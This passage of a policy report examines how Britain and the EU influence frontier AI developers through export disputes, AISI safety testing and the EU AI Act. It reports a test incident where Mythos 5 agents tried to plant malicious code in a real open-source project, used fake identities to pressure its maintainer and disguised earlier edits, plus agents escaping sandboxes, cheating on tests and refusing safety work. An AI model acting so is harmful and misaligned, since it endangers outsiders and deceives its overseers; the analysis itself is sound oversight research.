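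### Closer to Washington, or further away?

Most of these governments did both. The EU joined Pax Silica, the American supply-chain initiative, in the same weeks that it was complaining about lost access. A.J. Bhadelia, who handles government affairs at the Canadian developer Cohere, told Axios that governments were deciding to work with American technology where they could and "build around what we can't".

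The search for alternatives began before the cut-off. Britain had already set up a £500 million fund for its own AI companies, and the Commission had announced its plans for technological independence. The cut-off gave supporters of these policies a vivid example, but it did not settle how to proceed. According to The Decoder, some European researchers wanted massive joint investment, while others thought Europe could not compete and should secure access through contracts and trade policy.

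This mostly fits the earlier prediction that dependent countries would respond to a cut-off by trying to restore access or find substitutes. In their reported appeals, allies were in effect asking the American government to loosen a restriction it had imposed on security grounds, not asking it or Anthropic for stricter safeguards. If they had succeeded, they would have influenced a safety choice, but perhaps without making AI safer.

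There is a reasonable argument that wider access would have been safer. Chatham House points out that the restrictions also shut out foreign safety institutes and people who defend computer systems, which leaves governments with less evidence and less trust during a shared crisis. That supports giving selected testers and defenders access to Mythos 5, but it is a much weaker argument for selling Fable 5 to everyone.

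### Did the allies bring about the reversal?

The answer is probably no. Lutnick credited Anthropic's progress on security, and Fortune (2026) reported that officials had told the company they would lift the restrictions once it addressed their concerns. Anthropic then trained the new classifier and made its commitments, and the controls ended. Officials may have had other motives, but their explanation fits the order of events.

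American opposition may have helped. More than 80 cybersecurity leaders called for an end to the restrictions. In a letter dated 18 June and published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked Lutnick for the legal and factual grounds for the order. Export lawyers doubted that the order was lawful, because customers use these models remotely and nobody ships them abroad. The risk of losing in court would have given the administration another reason to settle.

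The first organisations to regain Mythos 5 were all American, and foreign partners were still waiting when the controls ended. This suggests that allied pressure was not decisive, since allies should otherwise have been among the first to benefit. In a roughly comparable case, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 broadly after 13 days. The Axios account credits testing by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and meetings with officials, and does not mention foreign governments. American officials apparently did not need allied pressure to change their minds.

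The allies may have had a smaller, indirect effect. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met Trump at the G7 summit, and Trump later said he no longer considered the company a threat to national security. France hosted the summit, so it may have helped to repair relations between Trump and the company.

Foreign users also benefited from Anthropic's inability to tell foreigners from Americans. Its American customers lost the models too, so they had the same reason to complain. A developer that could check nationality would have cut off only foreigners. After the order, lawyers began advising companies to find out which of their staff are foreign nationals and how they access frontier models. These preparations make it more likely that allies will have to object without the support of American customers next time.

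The episode is a weaker test of leverage than it first appears. A good natural experiment would compare allies that lost access with similar allies that kept it, but the order treated all allies alike. Britain got no exemption for its testing institute, nor did the EU for its large market or South Korea for its memory chips. But none of their reported appeals included a threat to withhold anything, so the episode did not test Snyder's account of leverage. Even if South Korea had stopped chip exports at once, 18 days might have been too short for American companies to use up their stocks.

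### Access since the summer

Foreign access remained uneven after the controls ended. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* summarises a Financial Times report that Anthropic released the model on 1 September without first giving it to the UK AI Security Institute, although it gave comparable American organisations access. This was reportedly the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch. ENISA began testing the older Mythos 5 in September after months of talks, but did not have Mythos 5.1.

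British officials feared that American companies were becoming more protectionist. Anthropic gave no public reason for reportedly withholding Mythos 5.1 from the UK's safety testing institute. This single case may not reflect a policy, and the British government pointed out that the institute had recently tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release (ITPro, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*).

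In June, Britain could ask Washington to lift an order that American customers also wanted lifted. If Anthropic made this decision on its own, there is no order to lift, and its American customers lose nothing when it doesn't send a model to a foreign tester.

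## The record of safety institutes: testing as a source of influence

The American government probably had a part in Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos 5.1 from British testers. Later in September, Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) until American agencies had tested them. Stan's summary of the report, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026), quotes Anthropic as saying that it was coordinating wider access with the American government. Britain could not insist on access, because AISI tests models only with their developers' agreement.

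### From access to a safer product

A safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks. To influence a developer, it first needs an agreement that gives it access to a model, preferably before release. Its staff then look for dangerous abilities and ways around the model's safeguards. They report what they find to the developer, which can fix the problem, delay the launch or do nothing.

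A fix counts as influence only if the developer would not have made it anyway. Suppose developers launch ten models. A safety institute gets access to eight and finds a serious weakness in four, and the developers fix three. If the developers' own staff would have caught two of those three in time, the institute has made one launch in ten safer. Skilled testers improve this result mainly by finding problems the developer would have missed.

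A government can learn to test frontier models without building one. It needs specialists and enough computing power to run other people's models, which costs far less than training one.

### What AISI can and cannot demand

Britain set up AISI in November 2023, at the time of the Bletchley Park summit, after putting £100 million into the taskforce that preceded it. AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Stan notes that Bloomberg calls it the world's best-funded government-backed AI body. It had more than 30 researchers by May 2024, according to AISI, and more than 100 technical staff by 2025. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that it has recruited well despite paying less than the companies do.

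Developers that cooperate with AISI give it more access than customers get. Its staff can switch off some of the filters that block dangerous requests, which lets them measure what a model can do. For a study published in October 2026, they could also read the full reasoning produced by eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Neither company would normally show this reasoning to the other, so AISI can make comparisons that a developer cannot make alone.

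AISI has no legal power to compel a company to share a model, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that Parliament would have to legislate to change this. The EU, by contrast, has legal powers to evaluate models. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI says it wants to help the industry agree on good practice, which could later become formal standards, and is not seeking to impose requirements on developers.

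### Fixes that followed tests

The best evidence that AISI changes products comes from September 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic described their work with government testers. OpenAI said AISI had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in the safeguards that stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping with biological weapons. Some of these reports led it to change its products and filters. It also fixed two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent within one working day after AISI's American counterpart reported them. Anthropic said government testers had found an attack that worked so broadly that the company restructured its safeguards. AISI's own post on these collaborations described them as voluntary.

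The companies' statements are stronger evidence than a tester's claim about its own importance, because they connect particular findings to particular fixes. But the companies chose which cases to describe, and they benefit from appearing responsive. Their own staff might have found some of the flaws later anyway.

All these fixes were fairly easy to make, most customers would not have noticed them, and none involved cancelling a launch. They fit the prediction that middle powers succeed more often with safety choices that require little sacrifice from the other side.

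More recent evidence is less specific. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, citing the annual report of AISI's parent department. A list of vulnerabilities does not show how many the developers fixed. Testing can also miss vulnerabilities. AISI helped test Fable 5's safeguards, but Amazon researchers later got past them.

### Tests with no known effect on a developer

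Many of AISI's tests produce knowledge but no known change by the developer. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of whether four models would sabotage safety research. The tests found no confirmed sabotage, although models frequently refused to do the work. One of the models was a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, so Anthropic could have used the result before launch, but the study does not mention any resulting change.

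In July 2026 AISI reported that every model in one analysis sometimes tried to cheat on its hacking tests. One attempt could have succeeded against a less secure testing system, and AISI responded by tightening its own security. Other publications measure how fast hacking skills are improving. These may help a minister or a bank prepare for attacks, but a developer can read them without changing what it does.

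The influence of a reassuring test result is especially hard to assess. The result may give a developer the confidence to launch on time, or the developer may have planned to launch anyway.

### The July 2026 test

Later that month, AISI's own testing endangered people. Its staff had told AI agents to break into a simulated computer network, given them internet access to download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

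Some agents looked for a solution outside the simulation. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. It created fake identities to press a maintainer into approving the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI's *Incident Report* found no resulting real-world harm, though in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

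AISI reviewed all 122 runs of the test:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%. The 21% figure may overstate how often Mythos 5 would start doing this unprompted, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and reusable accounts on the internet, and later agents found and used them.

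AISI's choices helped cause the incident. In some runs it had set up the task incorrectly, so the agent wrongly concluded that it could not succeed within the intended limits. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because earlier models had not seemed to need the instruction. It also had no real-time monitoring for this test. The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, and AISI's general security monitoring flagged them on 28 July. Staff stopped all the runs within about an hour.

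Outside experts differed in their judgments of AISI. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American (*AI agents went rogue again*) that "you just don't test without monitoring". Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, called the experiment "good science and reasonable practice" but agreed that monitoring should have been in place from the start.

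The maintainer had never agreed to take part in a British government experiment. A tester that removes a model's safeguards has to replace them with its own, which becomes harder as models improve. Poor containment could lead to a serious accident that harms the public and gives developers a good reason to refuse the institute access, which would weaken its influence.

### What AISI and Anthropic did next

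AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. By 1 October it had tightened its controls on internet access, introduced live monitoring and reviewed how it designs tests, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre. It then resumed most of its testing, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Hacking tests used to give models internet access by default, but staff now have to justify it in each case. The incident clearly changed a safety choice, but it was a choice AISI made about its own testing.

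On 23 October AISI published its investigation of why the model had behaved this way. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in a simulation with no internet connection. They found that Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for treating the maintainer as part of the exercise. It also frequently continued the attack in situations where, when asked separately, it answered that attacking would harm a real person. Six of the seven models compared, including two from OpenAI, showed the same inconsistency, so the problem was not confined to the company whose model had caused most of the trouble.

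Anthropic's first public response was a cautious statement that the incident showed the need for a broader conversation about testing AI agents safely (Axios, *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026). It later investigated the incident itself and published the results on the same day as AISI. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs. The company judged that the model had shown severe overreach and dishonesty (Arghire, *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, 2026).

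The two organisations shared findings throughout. They agreed that a few researchers on each side could read the complete test records and a larger group could read versions without sensitive information. AISI also gave the records to METR, an independent evaluator, for review. Anthropic kept cooperating after a public embarrassment, which suggests that an institute can publish bad news without immediately losing a developer's help.

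It is harder to show that AISI's findings made Anthropic's models safer. Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, did not attack in any of the replays, but the researchers suspect this was partly because it more often recognised that it might be in a test. AISI and Anthropic disagree about how much of the improvement in newer models comes from better training and how much from this awareness, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

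Even if training explains all of it, Anthropic had other reasons to act. On 30 July, five days before AISI published its report, Anthropic had disclosed three break-ins by its models. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses those incidents together with the British one. Opus 5.5 was released eight weeks after AISI's discovery, which left little time for the finding to shape the model. The British incident probably added to the pressure on Anthropic, but outsiders can't tell whether it changed the result.

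### Washington interrupts access

The White House request in September affected several models. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Opus 5.5 was the second new model in a month that Anthropic had not submitted to AISI. Stan reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. American officials wanted to make sure that US systems were secure before foreign partners received the models.

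A senior official told Politico that this had been American policy for every new frontier model. But AISI had recently tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, so either the policy was newer than the official implied or American agencies had finished with that model first.

The July incident might have made American officials more reluctant to share, but no one has produced evidence of this. They gave a different reason, and they had already restricted foreign access in June. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that the administration was choosing which companies could use new models. A British tester now needs the developer to agree and the American government not to object.

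The administration dropped its request in October, according to a Telegraph story summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that Britain regained access after 17 days, which is the time between the two press reports, on 24 September and 11 October. Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, about 40 days before the reversal.

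Nobody has explained publicly why the administration changed its mind. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, met President Trump at the United Nations on 22 September and may have raised the matter. American agencies may also have finished their reviews, or the developers may have asked for permission to resume. If British persuasion did work, it won a concession that required little of the United States, without any known threat, which would fit Risse-Kappen's theory. The success would be modest, because Britain recovered only what it had before.

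AISI's October study included Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, but both had launched weeks earlier. Even this short delay mattered, because a finding made after launch can lead to a later fix but cannot change the decision to release.

### The American counterpart

AISI's closest partner is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the US Department of Commerce. A British post from October 2026 calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which appears to be its new name. In April 2024 the two institutes agreed to test models jointly, share access to them and exchange staff. AISI reports that later that year they tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release.

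This partnership is the kind of cross-border coalition that Risse-Kappen describes, but its influence has limits. Years of joint technical work did not prevent the White House request in September, which came from a different office.

CAISI could also substitute for AISI. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the White House completed a voluntary scheme for testing the hacking abilities of American models. As American government testers gain experience, developers need British testers less. On Snyder's reasoning, Britain's leverage should then shrink unless AISI can find problems that CAISI misses.

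### The international network

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in 2024 and has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China is not a member. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The British and American institutes have also dropped "safety" from their names.

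The network works mostly on testing methods. In a joint exercise in July 2025, members tried out ways of testing AI agents for fraud, cyber threats and leaks of sensitive information. In July 2026 they met in Seoul and completed their first guide to good practice. AISI has made separate agreements with Australia and Germany, and institutes in several countries use its free testing software, Inspect.

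Common methods could make the members' findings harder for a developer to dismiss. If the Japanese, Canadian and British institutes each found the same weakness using the same test, the developer could not easily blame one team's mistake. But agreeing on a method does not give any member access to a model, and the guide does not oblige developers to do anything. The network has given middle powers a say in how governments measure AI, but it has not yet shown that it can make a developer change a release.

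American membership helps the network obtain expertise and keep its methods compatible with CAISI's. It also makes members unlikely to use the network to put joint pressure on the United States, since they could hardly plan a threat like that of the three suppliers in the earlier example with their American patron present.

### Testing Chinese models

AISI can download and test China's open-weight models without asking anyone's permission. In July 2026, AISI and CAISI assessed Kimi K3, made by the Beijing company Moonshot, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models at hacking. A separate study found that two other Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months before them. AISI reports that the gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025.

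Neither Washington nor Beijing can easily stop an institute from testing a model whose files are public, but such tests usually come too late to affect the launch, and the developer cannot recall the files to fix a weakness. AISI has announced collaborations with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, but none with a Chinese developer. The British and American governments learned from the joint test of Kimi K3 how far behind a Chinese rival was, but the test is not known to have changed a safety choice in China.

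### Can a tester depend on the companies it tests?

Critics of voluntary testing worry that an institute will soften its findings to keep its access. Without being dishonest, it might choose harmless subjects, delay publication until a product has launched, or report a problem privately and say nothing when the developer ignores it.

Defenders reply that developers need tests that other people believe. A company always has a reason to call its own model safe, so its word alone persuades few customers or governments. A lenient outside tester does not help much either. Suppose that customers think a new model has a 60% chance of being safe, and that a strict tester would give a favourable result to 90% of safe models and 30% of unsafe ones. After a favourable result, their confidence should rise to

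(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3) ≈ 82%.

If fear of losing access led the tester to pass 80% of unsafe models, a pass would raise their confidence only to 63%. These figures are invented, and AISI does not certify models as safe, but they show why a developer can benefit from a tester that sometimes reports embarrassing results. The argument is weakest for a company that expects to do badly, because it would prefer a lenient tester or none, and a voluntary system allows it to choose either.

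AISI's record gives the defenders some support. It disclosed the July incident within a week of discovering it. On 28 September, while the White House request was still in force, it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. An institute anxious to please OpenAI could have waited to publish. But outsiders see only the findings that AISI publishes, so they cannot rule out that it withholds others.

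Developers' need for credible tests does not necessarily give Britain leverage, because AISI is not the only credible tester. When Anthropic investigated its other incidents, it gave METR, an American non-profit, access to its records and allowed employees to share confidential information with the group. The company could therefore get a respected outside opinion without involving a foreign government. If AISI refused to test a model, the developer would lose some free expertise but could still launch the model.

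Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI should rely less on early access. They want it to help build a British industry of private testing firms and to research ways of verifying claims about AI systems. This would make the institute harder to shut out, but it would also move some of its effort away from testing before launch, when a finding can still change the launch.

If British law required developers to submit models for testing before selling them in Britain, a developer could no longer refuse and keep its British customers. But if the American government told it not to hand over a model, it might have to leave the British market or break one country's rules. Whether it would comply with the British law depends on how much its British sales are worth to it.

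## The record of regulators: the EU AI Act and access to the European market

Under EU law, unlike in Britain, a developer that sells one of the most capable AI models must test it, reduce its risks and let the European Commission, the EU's executive body, evaluate it on request. The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026, so there is much more evidence of how developers behaved before they faced enforcement than of how they respond to it.

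### How a European rule can change an American product

The Brussels effect, a term coined by the legal scholar Anu Bradford, is the spread of EU rules abroad because firms find it cheaper to follow one strict standard everywhere. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025), a critical account of the theory, explains that companies fear exclusion from a large market and so adopt its rules even where they have no legal force. Governments may then adopt the rules too. *EU Digital Regulation and Guatemala* (2025) predicts that Guatemalan companies that have to meet EU standards will lobby their government to impose the same standards on their competitors.

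Besides a large market, the EU needs a rule that is costly to follow in Europe alone, and companies must expect the EU to enforce it. Suppose a developer earns a profit of $500 million a year in Europe. The invented figures below, in millions of dollars a year, show what three European rules might cost it.

| European rule | Follow it everywhere | Follow it only in Europe | Leave Europe | Cheapest response |
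|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra risk documents for customers | 20 | 10 | 500 | Supply them only in Europe |
| Safer training of the model | 60 | 150 | 500 | Change the model everywhere |
| Six more months of testing before launch | 2,000 | 250 | 500 | Launch late in Europe |

Only the training rule has a Brussels effect, meaning that developers follow it worldwide, because following it in Europe alone would require them to build and maintain a second model. The testing rule delays only the European release, which costs the developer half a year of European profit, while customers elsewhere get the model on the original date.

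The developer could also ignore the training rule and risk a fine. If its worldwide sales are $20 billion, a fine of 3% of sales would be $600 million. Changing the model costs $60 million, so obeying is cheaper only if the developer thinks the chance of that fine is above 10%.

Researchers disagree about which of these rules the EU's AI law resembles. Schwab and colleagues summarise an argument by Joel Christoph, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, that companies can more easily limit their compliance to one region under the AI law than they could under European privacy law. Privacy law made companies rebuild their data systems, and they had no reason to keep a weaker version for other countries. With AI, a company can sell the same model everywhere and give only Europeans the full documentation. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, where the rules may eventually require changes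 to the model itself. Schwab and colleagues also cite Iradukunda, who argues that the EU's safety measures already apply to the model, so developers that accept them will follow them worldwide.

Some of the Act's duties probably help people outside the EU more than others. Protecting a model against theft helps people everywhere, but a developer can report an incident to Brussels without telling anyone else.

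### When developers hold products back

Companies have delayed or withheld several AI products in the EU. Google released its Bard chatbot in more than 180 countries and territories in May 2023 but did not launch it in the EU until July, after Ireland's data protection regulator had asked for more information. In June 2024 Apple postponed its Apple Intelligence features in the EU and blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. European iPhone users got them the following spring. In July 2024 Meta said it would keep its next multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, out of the EU because it considered regulation there unpredictable.

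These disputes were mainly about privacy and competition, so they are weak evidence of how developers would respond to safety rules. They do confirm that delaying entry to the European market is a realistic option. Delay is most attractive when the rules are unclear, European sales are small, or the company would lose little to competitors by entering later.

A single national regulator can sometimes get a quick change by forcing a product off its market. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. It restored the service about four weeks later with clearer privacy information, an age check and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training, though none of these changes was expensive.

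When a company keeps a model off the EU market, the Commission can also do less about it. The AI Act regulates only models that companies place on that market, according to *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

### The duties and the Code of Practice

The AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can perform a wide range of tasks. Stricter duties apply to models with systemic risk, meaning that their advanced abilities could cause large-scale harm. METR (2026) explains that these duties cover companies that train a model for the European market with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, can exempt a model above the EU threshold or include one below it.

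The text of the law, in Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, sets four duties for developers of these models:

- They must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including tests in which people deliberately try to make it misbehave.
- They must assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, sale or use.
- They must keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay.
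- They must protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack.

Because these duties are broad, the Commission appointed independent experts to write a Code of Practice, which it published on 10 July 2025. Companies can show that they comply with the law by following the Code. Under its Safety and Security chapter, which deals with systemic risk, signatories must always consider four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) notes that signatories also promise to base decisions about developing and releasing a model on whether its systemic risks are acceptable.

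All the Western frontier developers took part in drafting the Code, according to *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI. Their involvement may have made the Code more practical, but it also gave them a chance to resist demands they disliked.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* reported that Meta refused to sign, claiming that the Code restricts innovation. None of the best-known Chinese developers, such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, is on the list.

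Companies that do not sign must still obey the law if they sell in Europe, and must find another way to prove that they do. This gives the EU legal authority over Chinese developers that other middle powers mostly lack. The law may be hard to enforce against a company that earns little in Europe, particularly if Europeans have already downloaded its model.

### What the Commission can do now

The Commission can request documents, evaluate a model, and require a developer to reduce a risk. In serious cases it can restrict a model's sale, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under European Commission's *Article 101*, the same limit applies to a company that refuses to provide documents or access to a model. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, 3% would be more than €9 billion, according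 to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the rules for using these powers. Evaluators can ask for any access the developer's own employees have, including to the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). They can also make the company switch off logs that would reveal what they examined. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the company has broken the law, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening proceedings.

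On paper, the AI Office's powers go well beyond those of Britain's AI Security Institute, but the office is short of staff. The Next Web reported that the unit with the new powers had 36 people when those powers took effect. Fortune (2026) reported that the EU was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies.

According to the law firm WSGR, the AI Office prefers to start with informal talks, which it calls technical compliance dialogues. Models that went on sale before 2 August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply.

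Christoph compares the AI Office's position with the early enforcement of the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months. It fined nobody in the first year, but according to Christoph, platforms began to take their duties more seriously. Frontier developers might respond the same way if they believe a fine will eventually follow.

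### Did the Code change what developers do?

Much of the visible evidence for the Code's influence consists of practices that developers had already adopted or that California would have required anyway, so it does not show that the Code had an effect.

Safety frameworks, which describe how a company will identify and reduce severe risks, are the best example. Companies began publishing them in September 2023, and sixteen promised to do so at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 (METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025)). Anthropic and OpenAI both updated theirs in spring 2025, before the final Code came out. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish a framework.

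The Code also asks developers to describe how they intend a model to behave. OpenAI and Anthropic already published such descriptions voluntarily, and GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* says the Code formalises the practice. This commitment could stop a company from quietly abandoning the practice later, but so far there is no clear case of this happening.

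The details of the frameworks are better evidence of European influence. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the risks in its framework, two months after the Code listed it as one of its four dangers. California's definition of catastrophic risk does not include manipulation as a separate category. Another developer's framework, available from METR (2025), uses the Code's four categories and estimates when the company's models may reach higher levels of risk. Such a close match is unlikely to be a coincidence. It is harder to tell whether the developers now run tests they would otherwise have skipped or only describe their existing tests in European terms.

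xAI's case is less clear. On 31 July 2025 the company announced that it would sign the safety chapter (Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025)), and its finished framework is dated 20 August. But it had promised at Seoul to produce a framework and had published a draft in February. The Code may have affected when xAI finished the document more than whether it wrote one.

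The Code probably has its most distinctive effect through the frameworks and the report on each model that signatories must send to the AI Office, out of public view. The law firm Freshfields describes compulsory submissions to regulators as central to the European approach. A middle power now receives safety information from companies it does not host. That information can change a safety choice only if the AI Office finds a problem in it and persuades or forces the developer to act.

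Some companies seem to have done little to meet more burdensome duties while the Commission could not enforce them. In January 2026, Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* reported that several major developers were slow to disclose their training data. Detailed disclosure could help authors and publishers sue them, so companies had more reason to resist this duty than the duty to write a safety framework.

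### Questions about agents that escaped

The first major test of the Commission's powers came in July 2026, when Anthropic disclosed three break-ins and OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had escaped a test environment to hack Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models.

EU officials said in a report carried by Euronext that both companies told the Commission about the incidents before making them public. This is some of the better evidence of European influence on disclosure. According to Freshfields, California's definition of a critical safety incident covers loss of control only if it causes injury. Nobody is known to have been injured, so California probably did not require a report on that ground. However, both companies later published accounts of the incidents, so the Commission may have gained only earlier notice.

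In late August the Commission sent formal information requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, its first regulatory move under the new powers (Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the escapes. The AI Office had judged the documents the two companies provided voluntarily insufficient, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

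Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The companies have to answer carefully, because the Commission can fine them for incorrect or misleading information even if it never proves that their containment was unlawful.

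On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. Two days later, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that a Commission spokesperson had said officials were still studying the companies' replies.

The questions cannot explain why the companies started to investigate and fix their containment in the summer, since the hacking of outsiders had given them ample reason. Later changes may be easier to trace to the Commission. In talks with it, a developer can offer specific commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding. If OpenAI or Anthropic accepted a containment measure in those talks that it had previously rejected, that would be strong evidence that a middle power had changed a safety choice.

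### Does the law cover research?

Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies to these incidents. Its definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. OpenAI and Anthropic could argue that their tests fell under this exemption.

There are two good reasons to think the Act can apply before a model is sold. The law requires developers to address systemic risks that come from a model's development, which would make little sense if everything before its sale were exempt. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) also explains that a model can count as being on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Some purely internal uses are exempt, but this exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk.

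The companies' case is strongest for tests of an experimental model that they had not put to any practical use, and weakest for tests of a model that Europeans could already buy, because the exemption ends when a model goes on the market. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, so officials seem ready to argue for a broad reading of the Act.

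If the companies' reading wins, the EU will have little say over containment during the months when a new model runs only inside the developer. It could still ask about that period once the model goes on sale in Europe, but an agent might have escaped by then. The Court of Justice of the European Union would probably settle the question if the Commission imposed a fine and the company appealed.

### Has American pressure weakened the rules?

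The American government has responded to the EU's digital laws with entry bans and tariff threats. In December 2025 the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act, and four campaigners from entering the United States. It accused them of pressing American platforms to censor opinions. President Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs after the EU fined Google $1 billion in July 2026 under the Digital Markets Act, as The Next Web reported. Both disputes were about online platforms and competition, not frontier AI.

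The EU has postponed other parts of the AI Act. A package of amendments known as the AI Omnibus moved the main rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027. The rules for AI built into products such as medical devices now start in August 2028. American pressure may have contributed, but European companies had also asked for a delay, and the technical standards were not ready.

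American pressure has not visibly weakened the text or timetable of the EU's duties on the most capable models, where a retreat on frontier AI would be easiest to see. The EU did not postpone these duties, and the Commission's powers began on the planned date, only weeks after the Google fine. The Commission sent its first requests the same month. The Omnibus also gave the AI Office more responsibility, including sole supervision of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

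The effect of American pressure on enforcement is harder to measure, because fear of tariffs, a small staff or a weak legal case could each make the Commission cautious. The EU has also been seeking access to Anthropic's most capable models, which gives it another reason to avoid a dispute. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht predicts that developers will enlist the American government whenever the rules become burdensome.

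The planned investigations may test this prediction, but only imperfectly. If the Commission dropped them, the research exemption could plausibly explain the decision without any influence from Washington. It would be much more suspicious if the Commission did nothing after an American developer refused to hand over documents about a model already on sale in Europe.

### Few other countries have binding rules

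Other middle powers could strengthen the European rules by adopting similar ones. In the earlier example, a developer would lose $500 million a year by leaving Europe. If the same training rule applied in other countries where the developer made another $1 billion a year in profit, leaving all of these markets would cost it $1.5 billion a year. But the testing rule would still not be global, because the developer could launch on time wherever that rule did not apply.

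Few governments have followed the EU so far. Schwab and colleagues mapped twenty jurisdictions as of 30 July 2026 and found that only the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models. Sixteen of the twenty had provisions in at least three of four areas (risk assessment, evaluation, prohibited uses or abilities, and the reporting of serious incidents), but only 22% of all the provisions were in binding law. Three-quarters of the binding instruments did not define general-purpose AI.

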